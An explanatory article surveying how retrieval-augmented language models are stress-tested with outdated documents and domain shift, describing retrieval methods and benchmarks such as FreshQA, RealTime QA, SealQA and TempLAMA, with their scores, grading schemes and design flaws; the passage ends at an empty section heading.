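# Stale evidence and shifted domains as stress tests for retrieval-augmented language models

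## How a retrieval-augmented model answers, and what a stress test changes

A retrieval-augmented language model answers a question in two steps. A search program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. Developers use it because a language model learns nothing new after its training ends. The model has never seen yesterday's news or a company's private files, and it often invents an answer when it doesn't know one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes retrieval as the default way to supply knowledge that a model did not acquire in training.

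The documents can also cause errors, because they may be out of date or come from a field the system wasn't tuned for. Evaluators create both situations on purpose and measure how the answers change.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks in mid-2022, "Which team does Peter Sagan ride for now?" Sagan, a professional cyclist, had moved from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses this transfer to introduce a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, for systems that store several versions of one fact. The question is time-sensitive because its right answer depends on when someone asks it, and in 2020 that answer was Bora-Hansgrohe. A grader therefore needs an evaluation date, the date as of which an answer counts as right or wrong.

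The system searches a collection of documents called a corpus. Designers usually split long documents into passages first. For example, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) splits a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia with 6 million articles into 20 million passages and treats each as a separate document. A corpus that covers cycling might hold a 2019 race report that places Sagan at Bora-Hansgrohe and a 2022 team page that places him at TotalEnergies.

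The retriever ranks these documents for a question. Keyword search usually uses a formula called BM25, which scores each document by the words it shares with the question. A rare word such as "Sagan" adds more to the score than a common one such as "team", and each repetition adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long documents, because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so "squad" in a passage doesn't count as a match for "team" in the question.

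Embedding search can find that passage. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system encodes the question in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, often measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists drawn as arrows. The encoder processes the corpus in advance, so only the question has to be encoded at search time. Tang and colleagues note that keyword search is often safer for names and identifiers. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

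Neither BM25 nor embedding search represents time. BM25 matches "2022" as a string, and nothing in its formula makes it later than "2019". A question that says "now" instead of naming a year contains no year to match. Embedding search has the same weakness because, according to *TEMPS* (2026), its encoders were never trained in temporal distinctions. Retrievers therefore score old and new versions of a fact much the same. A date stored beside a document does not affect the ranking unless a designer adds a rule for it, such as the bonus for recent documents in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025).

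Some systems then pass the best candidates to a reranker, a slower model that puts them in a better order, or to a filter that drops the ones it scores as useless. The remaining passages go into the prompt of the reader, the language model that writes the answer. In the simplest and most common design, the reader receives the question and the passages as one stretch of text, and nothing forces it to use the passages. It can also answer from its model memory, everything it retained from training. In newer "agentic" systems, the language model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but these systems use the same components.

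### Where the stress enters

Old documents enter through the corpus, where race reports remain after a rider changes teams. The 2019 report was correct when it was written, but by 2022 it was stale evidence, a document that no longer holds at the evaluation date. The answer it supports, Bora-Hansgrohe, is the superseded answer. Whether a document is stale depends on the fact's validity interval, the period during which the fact holds, and not on age alone. That interval may end a week after publication or last for decades. A 2019 report of where Sagan was born would still be correct in 2022.

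An unfamiliar domain can cause errors in more parts of the system. Domain shift is a change in subject, document type or question style between what a component was trained or tuned on and what it now has to handle. An encoder trained on everyday web questions may represent legal passages poorly, so that the right one never reaches the reader. The reader may also misinterpret the terms in a passage it does receive. Any trained filter or switch between the two is vulnerable too. Tang and colleagues point out that the small models that decide how much searching a question needs are fitted to one language model and one corpus, and make worse decisions when either changes. When answers get worse in a new domain, the final score alone does not show which component failed.

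Stale evidence also needs to be distinguished from stale model memory, because both can produce the same wrong answer. If the reader finished its training while Sagan still rode for Bora-Hansgrohe, it gives the outdated answer when asked in 2022 without any documents, and the team page from 2022 would correct it. If the reader learned of the transfer in training, it answers correctly without documents, but adding the old race report may make it answer wrongly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, separate the two cases by first asking each question without documents. They then count only the questions that the model got right, and measure how many of those answers become wrong when an outdated document is added to the prompt.

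### Changing one thing

That procedure is a paired comparison in which the same model answers the same question twice and only one element differs. If the questions were also harder or the documents longer, a drop in accuracy on old documents would be weak evidence that their age was the cause. Ahmed and colleagues therefore give their current and outdated documents the same format and vary only the recommendation. In another experiment, they keep the document identical and change only the evaluation date, so the same text is valid in one run and stale in the other.

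Most tests of stale evidence use one or more of four conditions. In the closed-book condition, the reader answers from memory, with no documents. In the others, it receives current evidence only, stale evidence only, or both. Murshed ran all four on 468 facts about people and organisations, using two readers, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, both much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Each document was a single sentence with no date.

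| Condition | Qwen2.5 14B, right answers | GLM-4.6, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| Current evidence only | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Stale evidence only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, current sentence first | 31.4% | 59.2% |
| Both, current sentence last | 85.0% | 63.7% |

Good retrieval adds 90 points to the closed-book score for Qwen2.5 and 74 for GLM-4.6 when the evidence is current. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the benchmark's reference answers stop at 2020 while its questions ask about the present. In the closed-book run, a model gets no credit for an answer that reflects a later transfer.

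Models scored lower when an old document appeared beside the current one than when they saw the current one alone. Qwen2.5 lost 14 or 68 points, depending only on which sentence came last, while GLM-4.6 lost 35 or 40. A test that mixes old and new documents without controlling their order can therefore show either a small or a large effect for a model like Qwen2.5.

Comparing closed-book scores with scores on stale evidence alone shows how an old document affects questions that the reader could already answer. Both readers fell to zero with the stale evidence, losing every answer they had right from memory, about 41 for Qwen2.5 and 114 for GLM-4.6. Scores stayed at 0.2% and 0% even when Murshed printed the year beside the sentence, which could have given the readers a reason to doubt it. However, few answers were at risk, particularly for Qwen2.5, and sentences this short give a reader little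 other information to use.

The current-evidence condition also helps locate the source of an error. A wrong answer from a complete system may mean that the retriever missed the right document or that the reader failed to use it. If an evaluator puts the right document into the prompt by hand, any remaining error comes from the reader or the grading. A right answer is harder to interpret, because the reader might have given it without the document. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval with a right answer only if the model could not give it without the evidence and the evidence changed the model's answer.

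An average score can hide the answers that retrieval made worse. A model that gets five of ten questions right from memory and six with documents may have gained one answer, or it may have gained three and lost two. Cao and colleagues measure such losses with the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. If the model gained three and lost two, its rate is 80%. The researchers tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with ordinary Wikipedia passages. Every model scored above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini, both since superseded, scored above 90%. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they had more right answers to lose.

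Domain shift is more difficult to test in pairs, because a question about tax law differs from one about cycling in more than its domain and may simply be harder. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own data. Models did worse on medical advice that had changed recently than on advice that had changed long ago, but the two sets contained different questions. A cleaner design keeps the unfamiliar questions fixed and changes one component, for instance by replacing a general retriever with one tuned on legal text.

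### Accuracy, hit rate and the penalised score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Grading free-text answers takes some care. Murshed's program checks whether the answer contains the current value from the answer key. Other evaluators have a second language model compare the answer with the key, which allows for different wording but introduces mistakes. The automatic judge that Ahmed and colleagues used matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 responses, so accuracy differences of one or two percentage points may not be meaningful.

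Hit rate at k, which measures only the retriever, is the share of questions for which at least one document of the wanted kind appears among the first k results. If the old race report ranks first for the Sagan question and the new team page fourth, the search scores a hit for current evidence at k = 5 but not at k = 1, and a hit for stale evidence at both. A high hit rate for current documents does not show how many old ones were also retrieved. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from successive versions of Wikipedia, reports the two rates separately.

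Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention, such as "I don't know", as equally bad, while a penalised score treats the wrong answer as worse. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,409 questions, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one, on the grounds that false statements harm users' trust more than missing answers do. Its automatic grading merges the top two grades, so a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average score is then the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

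Two systems that each answer ten questions can tie on accuracy and still differ widely on this score:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5 |
| System B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 |

System B guessed on three questions where System A abstained, and all three guesses were wrong. The scoring weights determine when guessing is better than abstaining. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining only when p is above one half. Under plain accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. A heavier penalty for wrong answers would raise the threshold, and a medical service might well want one.

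Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, four passages per question: one with the current answer and three distractors, which look useful but do not support the right answer. The model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one distractor, correct answers fell to 80.8% and wrong answers rose to 14.6%. Accuracy fell by 12 points, but the penalised score fell by 22, from 88.2% to 66.2%, because most of the lost correct answers became errors rather than abstentions.

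The smaller Qwen2.5 7B fell to −2.8% in the worst arrangement tested, which put the newest passages first and included five distractors in the prompt. Although it answered 38% of the questions correctly, it scored lower than a system that always abstained would have.

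## Time-sensitive questions written by people

A time-sensitive benchmark needs questions whose answers change and an up-to-date answer key. One way to build such a benchmark is to have people write the questions and keep checking the answers. Hand-written questions can be natural and deliberately tricky, but they are expensive because someone has to recheck every changeable answer for as long as the benchmark is in use.

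### Questions with a review date

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that evaluators still use. Language researchers and paid freelancers wrote the questions after seeing examples of four types:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions have answers that typically change over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
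- Fast-changing questions have answers that typically change within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- False-premise questions assume something untrue. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

A question's type can change. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, and would become fast-changing if he married again.

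Within each type, the writers produced one-hop and multi-hop questions. A one-hop question names everything needed to look up the answer ("Who is the CEO of Twitter?"). A multi-hop question requires an intermediate step, such as working out which building is the world's tallest before giving its height.

For each question, the writer also supplied a link to a reputable page that supports the answer and the year in which the answer last changed. The researchers checked the questions by hand, added other acceptable wordings of the answers and set a date for the next review. They dropped any question whose answer was likely to change more than once a week, because they could not have kept the answer key up to date. FreshQA therefore tests facts that last for weeks or years and does not cover live scores or breaking news.

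The researchers kept 500 questions for testing, 125 of each type, and set 100 aside for development. A quarter of the overall score therefore comes from false-premise questions, which are surely much rarer in ordinary use.

### Relaxed and strict grading

Vu and colleagues graded every answer in two ways. Under relaxed grading, a response gets credit if its main answer is correct, even if other details are outdated or invented. Under strict grading, it gets no credit if any statement is false or out of date.

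Suppose a user asks a model how many countries belong to the United Nations, and it replies that there were 193 as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The number was still right in 2023, so the reply passes under relaxed grading. It fails under strict grading because the user can't tell from it whether the number is still right. The same disclaimer doesn't count against a reply that Ali Daei was the first footballer to score 100 international goals, because that fact can't change. A model that credited Djokovic with the largest payout from a single tennis tournament, but named the wrong tournament, also passed under relaxed grading and failed under strict grading.

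In both modes, a model gets credit only if it commits to an answer rather than abstaining. If a question has a false premise, the model must say that the premise is wrong. For example, a model got no credit for answering "Zero" when asked how many times Jeremy Corbyn had served as prime minister.

Two of the researchers graded the same 100 answers and agreed on 99% of them in relaxed mode and 96% in strict mode. Their automatic grader, a language model shown worked examples, matched the human graders about as often. The maintainers, who publish the data as FreshLLMs, still consider human graders more reliable. Automatic graders may also have a weakness that depends on how fast a fact changes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced FreshQA's reference answers with different ones. Model graders followed the replacements more faithfully on fast-changing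 questions than on never-changing ones, probably because they leaned less strongly toward answers of their own. This is useful when the reference answers are current, but it makes the grader unlikely to detect outdated ones.

### Scores from April 2023

Vu and colleagues tested all the models on 26 April 2023, so the results are dated. Without search, the models scored between 0.8% and 32.0% under strict grading, and ChatGPT scored highest. The researchers then supplied GPT-4 with search results using a method they called FreshPrompt. It sends the question to Google, sorts the results from oldest to newest, and puts them in the prompt with their dates and sources, after five worked examples of how to reason about such evidence.

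| Question type | GPT-4 closed-book, strict | GPT-4 closed-book, relaxed | With FreshPrompt, strict | With FreshPrompt, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 69.0% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 35.2% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 14.4% | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| False-premise | 33.9% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 46.4% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

Scores on the slow-changing questions depend heavily on how strictly answers are graded. From memory, GPT-4 got the main answer right on about a third of these questions, but its responses rarely passed strict grading. Much of the difference is probably due to how often it mentions its cutoff date. On fast-changing questions, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the time. ChatGPT refused 16% of the time and scored lower.

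Search narrowed the gap between the two grades from 17.8 points to 2.2, so most of the outdated and invented details disappeared. Questions with fast-changing answers were still the hardest type. More evidence helped considerably, with GPT-4 scoring 61.4% under strict grading with one search result and 77.6% with 15. Sorting the text snippets by date instead of shuffling them added about two points, far less than the order effects Murshed found with two contradictory sentences. Real search results contain fewer direct contradictions and often repeat the right answer.

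Closed-book models got some answers right by luck. When Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series, and it had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could therefore give the right answer from old information. A test of changing facts can distinguish such luck from current knowledge only if the old and new answers differ.

### Who keeps the answers current

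Vu and colleagues acknowledged that some reference answers might go stale between updates. They say they update the set weekly or on request, and users can report errors by email or in the shared spreadsheet. Ecosyste.ms' *freshllms/freshqa*, a copy of the project page from 6 May 2025, lists dated versions going back to February 2024. Most are about a week apart, but none appeared between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025.

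There is less evidence of updates since then. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, an index of benchmark results, lists a FreshQA version dated 24 November 2025, so the updates probably continued at least until then. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), published in October, uses 49 fast-changing, multi-hop questions from FreshQA, none of which has 2026 as its reference year. Either the maintainers have slowed down or the researchers used an older version. A FreshQA score is hard to interpret without the date of the version used.

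### A news quiz every Saturday

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) avoided this upkeep in *RealTime QA* by replacing the questions each week instead of updating the answers. Every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT, they posted multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, about ten from each. They also ran each question through Google's search service, restricted to the three outlets, and shared the articles it found. Entrants could use those articles or find their own. Submissions closed when the next quiz appeared, so each question had an evaluation date within a week of its publication and its answer never needed revising.

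The questions were easy for people with a search engine. Using Google, the researchers answered 96.7% of 300 questions correctly. About one question in ten didn't require recent news. For example, one question began with the news that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer, but the answer was the year the browser first appeared.

From June 2022 to June 2023, Kasai and colleagues ran GPT-3 on 1,470 multiple-choice questions. It chose the right option 66.5% of the time with current news articles, 44.9% with no documents, and 43.9% with passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia passages, which were at least three and a half years out of date, were thus no better than no documents. But age wasn't the only difference between the two sources, because the news articles were found through Google and the encyclopedia passages through an embedding search. When the researchers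 replaced one option at random with "none of the above", the score with current news fell to 58.4%, so the model was worse at recognising that the right answer was missing than at choosing it from the options.

Most mistakes began with the retriever. Of GPT-3's free-form answers in the first six weeks, 52% were correct, 34% were wrong because the search had not found the right information, and 13% were wrong because GPT-3 misread what the search returned. On 8 July 2022, the quiz asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, but the search returned articles from August 2021 about Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, and GPT-3 answered with Cuomo's name. The prompt gave the dates of the question and every article, but over the same six weeks, including those dates raised multiple-choice accuracy only from 65.9% to 69.3%.

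RealTime QA's weekly releases appear to have ended in January 2024. *NeoQA* (2025) describes a dataset that runs from 16 June 2022 to 12 January 2024, so it collects later quizzes from archived web pages. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page now archives the released results and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong systems. *OKBench* (2025) points out that RealTime QA could release questions only as often as other people published the quizzes it drew on. The old questions are still useful for estimating when a model's knowledge ends, because each has a date.

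### Questions that search engines answer badly

By 2025, strong models could answer most questions that a top search result answers directly. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions for which a search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Six researchers, including Tu Vu, FreshQA's lead author, spent eight months writing them, and each question took more than an hour.

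One question is about the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results are about their 2018 Turing Award, but the right answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Because the older award is more famous, neither a page's relevance nor its popularity helps. Other questions have little to do with time and involve counting rows in a table, reading a chart, or telling two similar events apart. Only 13.7% of the questions require a system to track how something changed, and 25.2% have fast-changing answers. The total score mainly measures difficult research, so the breakdown by question type is more informative about stale evidence.

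SealQA has three subsets. To build Seal-0, the main one, Pham and colleagues tried each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without search. They revised the questions until the models failed and kept only the 111 that every model got wrong in 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard adds 143 difficult questions that did not meet this rule, for a total of 254. LongSeal uses the same 254 questions but supplies the documents, so it involves no live search.

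The freshness labels are the same as FreshQA's, without the false-premise type. This table gives the Seal-Hard results from 2025, with the reasoning models at their high-effort setting:

| Model | Search | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 21.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 17.7% | 24.3% | 17.2% | 20.5% |
| o3 | Built-in | 39.2% | 36.9% | 17.2% | 32.7% |
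| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 32.9% | 24.3% | 6.2% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | FreshPrompt | 15.2% | 9.9% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5 | None | 48.1% | 42.3% | 17.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 64.6% | 69.4% | 53.1% | 63.8% |

Fast-changing questions were the hardest for every model tested, both with and without search. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also gained more from search on these questions than on any other group. The group has only 64 questions, so each answer is worth 1.6 points and small differences mean little.

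DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when it received search results. With search, it correctly answered about 16 fewer slow-changing questions and 14 fewer never-changing ones, but one more fast-changing question. This suggests that misleading pages led it to abandon correct answers. The method of search probably contributed. DeepSeek-R1 received one fixed batch of results through FreshPrompt and could not search again, while GPT-5 could use the search built into ChatGPT. GPT-4.1, tested both ways, scored 20.5% with built-in search and 14.6% with FreshPrompt, slightly below its score without any documents. The score of R1-0528, a revised version of the DeepSeek model, fell less, from 19.3% to 15.4%, as calculated from its scores on the three groups of questions.

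GPT-5 reached 43.2% on Seal-0 with search and 15.3% without. Pham and colleagues ran it after publishing the questions, and they could not rule out that the questions were in its training data or that its searches had turned up the dataset. They also reported that more reasoning effort did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. On Seal-0, o3 answered 13, 19 and 16 of the 111 questions correctly at low, medium and high effort (11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%). The three-question difference between medium and high is too small to establish a decline.

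### Finding one good page among many

For LongSeal, Pham and colleagues paired each question with one document that contains or implies the right answer and up to 50 distractors. They collected the distractors from Google's top ten results, from ten more results limited to pages from before 2023, and from searches on three related questions. They used GPT-4o mini to remove any page that might reveal the right answer. They deliberately included older pages to add conflict, since a page from 2022 may support an outdated answer to a question about 2025.

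Each model then received the good document and 12, 20 or 30 distractors. When the good document came first, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 32.7% with 12 distractors to 29.5% with 30, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's fell from 24.0% to 3.9%. The position of the good document made little difference, unlike in earlier studies, where models tended to miss material in the middle of a long prompt.

Old pages may have caused some of these errors, but the results don't show how many, because Pham and colleagues mixed them with other distractors and reported one score for both. Ouyang and colleagues isolated the effect of old pages by swapping a single distractor for an outdated passage. LongSeal is better evidence that models struggle with many plausible documents, some of them old. Even when the models received only the good document, GPT-4.1 got 48.0% right and o3-mini 56.7%, so a perfect filter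 would still have left about half the answers wrong.

### What a score means when failure selects the questions

FreshQA's writers chose questions by type, while RealTime QA used whatever questions newspapers published. Seal-0 contains only questions that certain models failed, so its scores can't be interpreted in the same way.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 score 0% on Seal-0 because of how its questions were selected, so the score is not a finding about either model. Nor does the selection rule prove that they can never answer these questions. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail 15 times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so some questions it can occasionally answer will pass the filter.

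The filtering also skews comparisons between models. Grok 4 scored 20.7% on Seal-0 and GPT-4.1 scored 0%, but only GPT-4.1 had every question it could answer removed beforehand. Seal-Hard has a milder form of the same problem, because 111 of its 254 questions are the ones in Seal-0. A model used in the filter can't score above 56% on Seal-Hard if it fails those 111 again. GPT-5, which wasn't used in the filter, answered 43% of the Seal-0 questions correctly, and its scores on the two sets imply about 80% on the other 143. Seal-0's difficulty is therefore partly specific to the models used to select its questions.

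Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2 of every 100 draft questions have a wrong key, and the models fail every attempt on 10 of the other 98. The filter then keeps 12 questions, and the share with a wrong key rises from 2% to one in six. Pham and colleagues guarded against this by having at least two reviewers and then an expert check each question.

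Some of the difficulty may still lie in the wording. One question asks which two countries share the longest continuous international border, and the answer key gives Kazakhstan and Russia. GPT-5 answered Canada and the United States, whose border is longer in total but includes a separate stretch along Alaska. It treated the fact as too stable to need a search. People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who had not written them tried 50 from Seal-Hard with unlimited Google searches and averaged 38.8%, compared with 28.0% for o3. When given five selected pages per question, one of which contained the answer, they reached 50.4%. On RealTime QA, people with Google had scored 96.7%.

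A low SealQA score therefore doesn't measure how often a system fails its ordinary users. Comparing the same model with and without search is more reliable, at least for models that weren't used to filter the questions, because both runs use the same questions. But the writers chose questions that produce bad search results, so DeepSeek-R1's loss shows that search can do serious harm, not that it usually does. On FreshQA's more ordinary questions, search nearly tripled GPT-4's strict score.

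Pham and colleagues have promised to keep reviewing SealQA's answers, and there is some sign that they do. The October 2026 study found a 2026 reference year for 21 of the 64 fast-changing questions from SealQA, but for none of the FreshQA questions.

### How often an answer changes

FreshQA and SealQA sort questions into three classes by how fast their answers change, but "fast-changing" covers both a fact that lasts a week and one that lasts most of a year. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduced RecencyQA, which divides the same range into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The benchmark tests only whether a model can predict how soon an answer will change, not whether it knows the answer. A system could use such predictions to decide whether to search at all, or how old a document it can trust.

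RecencyQA also records whether the rate at which a question's answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, may change every few hours during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues call such questions non-stationary. A question is stationary if its answer changes at a constant rate, as with the date of an annual conference. Of the 4,031 questions, 2,910 are stationary and 1,121 are non-stationary.

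People wrote only some of these questions. The researchers took 453 from FreshQA and others from two older datasets, and had Llama 3.3 70B generate the rest from descriptions of about 120 events. Llama also classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became its label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then voted on whether the question was stationary. If Llama's 13 answers differed, the researchers marked the question as non-stationary regardless of the vote. If the answers were identical but the vote was for non-stationary, they discarded the question.

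This procedure has two weak points. Piryani and colleagues chose 13 samples because that is one more than the number of classes, and wrote that this always produces a strict majority. Thirteen samples guarantee only that some class appears at least twice, so ties remain possible. More seriously, the override treats Llama's uncertainty as a property of the world. If Llama wavers between "a few months" and "a year" for a regular event, the question is labelled non-stationary. Six graduate students checked 240 questions, and their majority view matched the rate label 76% of the time and the stationarity label 78% of the time. The labels are good enough for comparing groups of questions, but individual labels are open to dispute.

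The researchers tested six open models, all well behind the strongest of late 2026. The best, Gemma 3 27B, picked the right class for 52% of the questions after seeing a few examples, and was within one class of the right answer for 79%.

Piryani and colleagues then added a sentence or two of context, such as a note that an event was under way. They concluded that context helps on non-stationary questions and often hurts on stationary ones. With examples in the prompt, context raised Gemma's accuracy on non-stationary questions from 41.5% to 49.4%. Without examples, it lowered Gemma's accuracy on stationary questions from 45.6% to 43.5%, perhaps because any mention of current events made the model more likely to predict that the answer was about to change.

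Context harms accuracy less consistently than that conclusion suggests. In 18 comparisons (six models, each with three prompt styles), context lowered accuracy on stationary questions in 5 and on non-stationary questions in 4. The size of the gains differed more clearly, with a median relative improvement of about 14% on non-stationary questions and 3% on stationary ones.

A harder test asked Gemma to classify the same question in two contexts where the correct classes differed. With examples in the prompt, it was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but it got both right only 15% of the time. If its successes in the two contexts had been independent, it would have got both right about 21% of the time. The shortfall suggests that Gemma tended to assign a question the same rate even when the context changed.

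## Time-sensitive questions generated from dated records

Programs can generate far more questions from dated records than people can write, and can sometimes update the answers too. Benchmark designers have used databases that store when a fact began and ended, successive versions of the same document, and archives of dated news. A date means something different in each source, which causes some of the errors in the answer keys.

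### Databases with validity intervals

Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with a start and an end date. Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs, for example, form a record like this:

| Club | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Real Madrid | 2009 | 2018 |
| Juventus | 2018 | 2021 |
| Manchester United | 2021 | 2022 |
| Al Nassr | 2023 | none |

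Each row gives a validity interval, so a program can turn it into questions by inserting the names and years into a template. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* to build TempLAMA, a test of language models' recall of facts that change. They kept 482,000 facts from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, each with a start or end date after 2010 and Wikipedia pages for both its subject and its object. They then chose the nine relations with the most subjects whose objects changed over time, including sports team, employer and head of government.

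For each relation, the researchers wrote one fill-in-the-blank template, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", and applied it to the 1,000 most frequent subjects. They generated a separate query for every year in which a fact held, which gave 50,310 queries for 2010 to 2020. The answer to the Ronaldo query is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. Both clubs should count as correct for 2018, the year of his transfer, because TempLAMA accepts every answer whose dates include the query's year.

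Dated records often give more than one correct answer for the same year. When Murshed reused TempLAMA for StaleBench, only 900 of 5,839 subject-relation pairs had a single answer in every year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), which still used TempLAMA in November 2026, also keeps only the years with one right answer. *TIME* (2025) uses newer facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikidata.

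Gaps in the database cause errors in the answer key. If a record has an end date but no start date, TempLAMA assumes that the fact already held in 2010. The answer key would then wrongly list a coach who arrived in 2016 as the answer for 2010 through 2015.

A model can also score well without using the year. In 70.69% of TempLAMA's questions, the right answer is the subject's most frequent answer, according to *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023). A model that always answered "Real Madrid" would be right about Ronaldo for nine of the eleven years. The paper's own dataset, TempReason, reduces this problem by keeping only subject-relation pairs with at least three dated facts.

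Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of T5, an early Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018. The best of their main models, which was given the year of each article, had an F1 score of 29.6 on queries about those years and 22.2 on queries about 2019 and 2020. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct answer. No version predicted a fact that changed after its training ended, so the points for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same.

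### Questions that name a date and questions that mean "now"

TempLAMA's queries name a year, so their answers do not change. Cristiano Ronaldo's team in 2012, for example, will always be Real Madrid. The question "Which team does Cristiano Ronaldo play for currently?" uses the same record, but its answer changes whenever he transfers.

A question's wording also determines which documents are stale. A match report from 2012 is good evidence for a question about 2012 but stale for one about the present. A system that always relies on the newest document may therefore do well on questions about the present and badly on questions about the past, so a benchmark needs both kinds of question to detect this weakness.

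*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) converts TempReason's dated templates into questions about the present. It replaces "in 2021" with "currently", and "before Real Madrid" with "before the current team". It also adds multi-hop questions, such as who coaches a player's current team. The dataset has 6,172 questions, including 3,290 multi-hop ones.

Each question has a stored query in SPARQL, the language for searching Wikidata. To find the current team, the query does the following:

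1. It collects every team that the database lists for the player with a start date.
2. It keeps those with no end date or an end date in the future.
3. It sorts them by start date, newest first.

To find a player's previous team, the query keeps the teams whose end date has passed and returns the one with the latest end date. The player and the relation stay the same, so anyone can rerun the query later and get an up-to-date answer. Meem and colleagues promised to rerun it every three months.

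The correct answer to the question about Ronaldo's club was Manchester United in December 2021 and Al Nassr in December 2023. Without documents, five models gave answers that were outdated by the later date: Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 answered Manchester United, Llama 2 7B answered Juventus, and Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL answered Real Madrid.

Most of the stored queries for multi-hop questions start from the intermediate answer. A query for the coach of a player's team, for example, starts from the team. If the player has moved, the program must update the team first, or it will return the current coach of the player's former team.

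Automatic refreshing also depends on the volunteers who maintain Wikidata. The query cannot find a new club that has no recorded start date. If nobody has entered a transfer, the old club remains the "current" answer. Meem and colleagues acknowledge that delays in Wikidata can make some answers outdated. They checked 1,000 answers by hand when they built the set, but that check does not cover later refreshes.

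The scores from January 2024 were low. GPT-3.5 answered 11.7% of the single-hop questions correctly from memory and 15.5% with passages found through Google. On multi-hop questions, retrieval lowered its score from 9.3% to 7.6%. Poor search results were the main cause, since the top five passages contained the needed evidence for only 19% of single-hop and 15% of multi-hop questions.

Outdated memory explains little of the closed-book result. GPT-3.5 got only 13.6% of the single-hop questions right even when graded against the answers for December 2021, just before its training data ended, so it probably never learned most of these facts.

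### Changes between versions of a document

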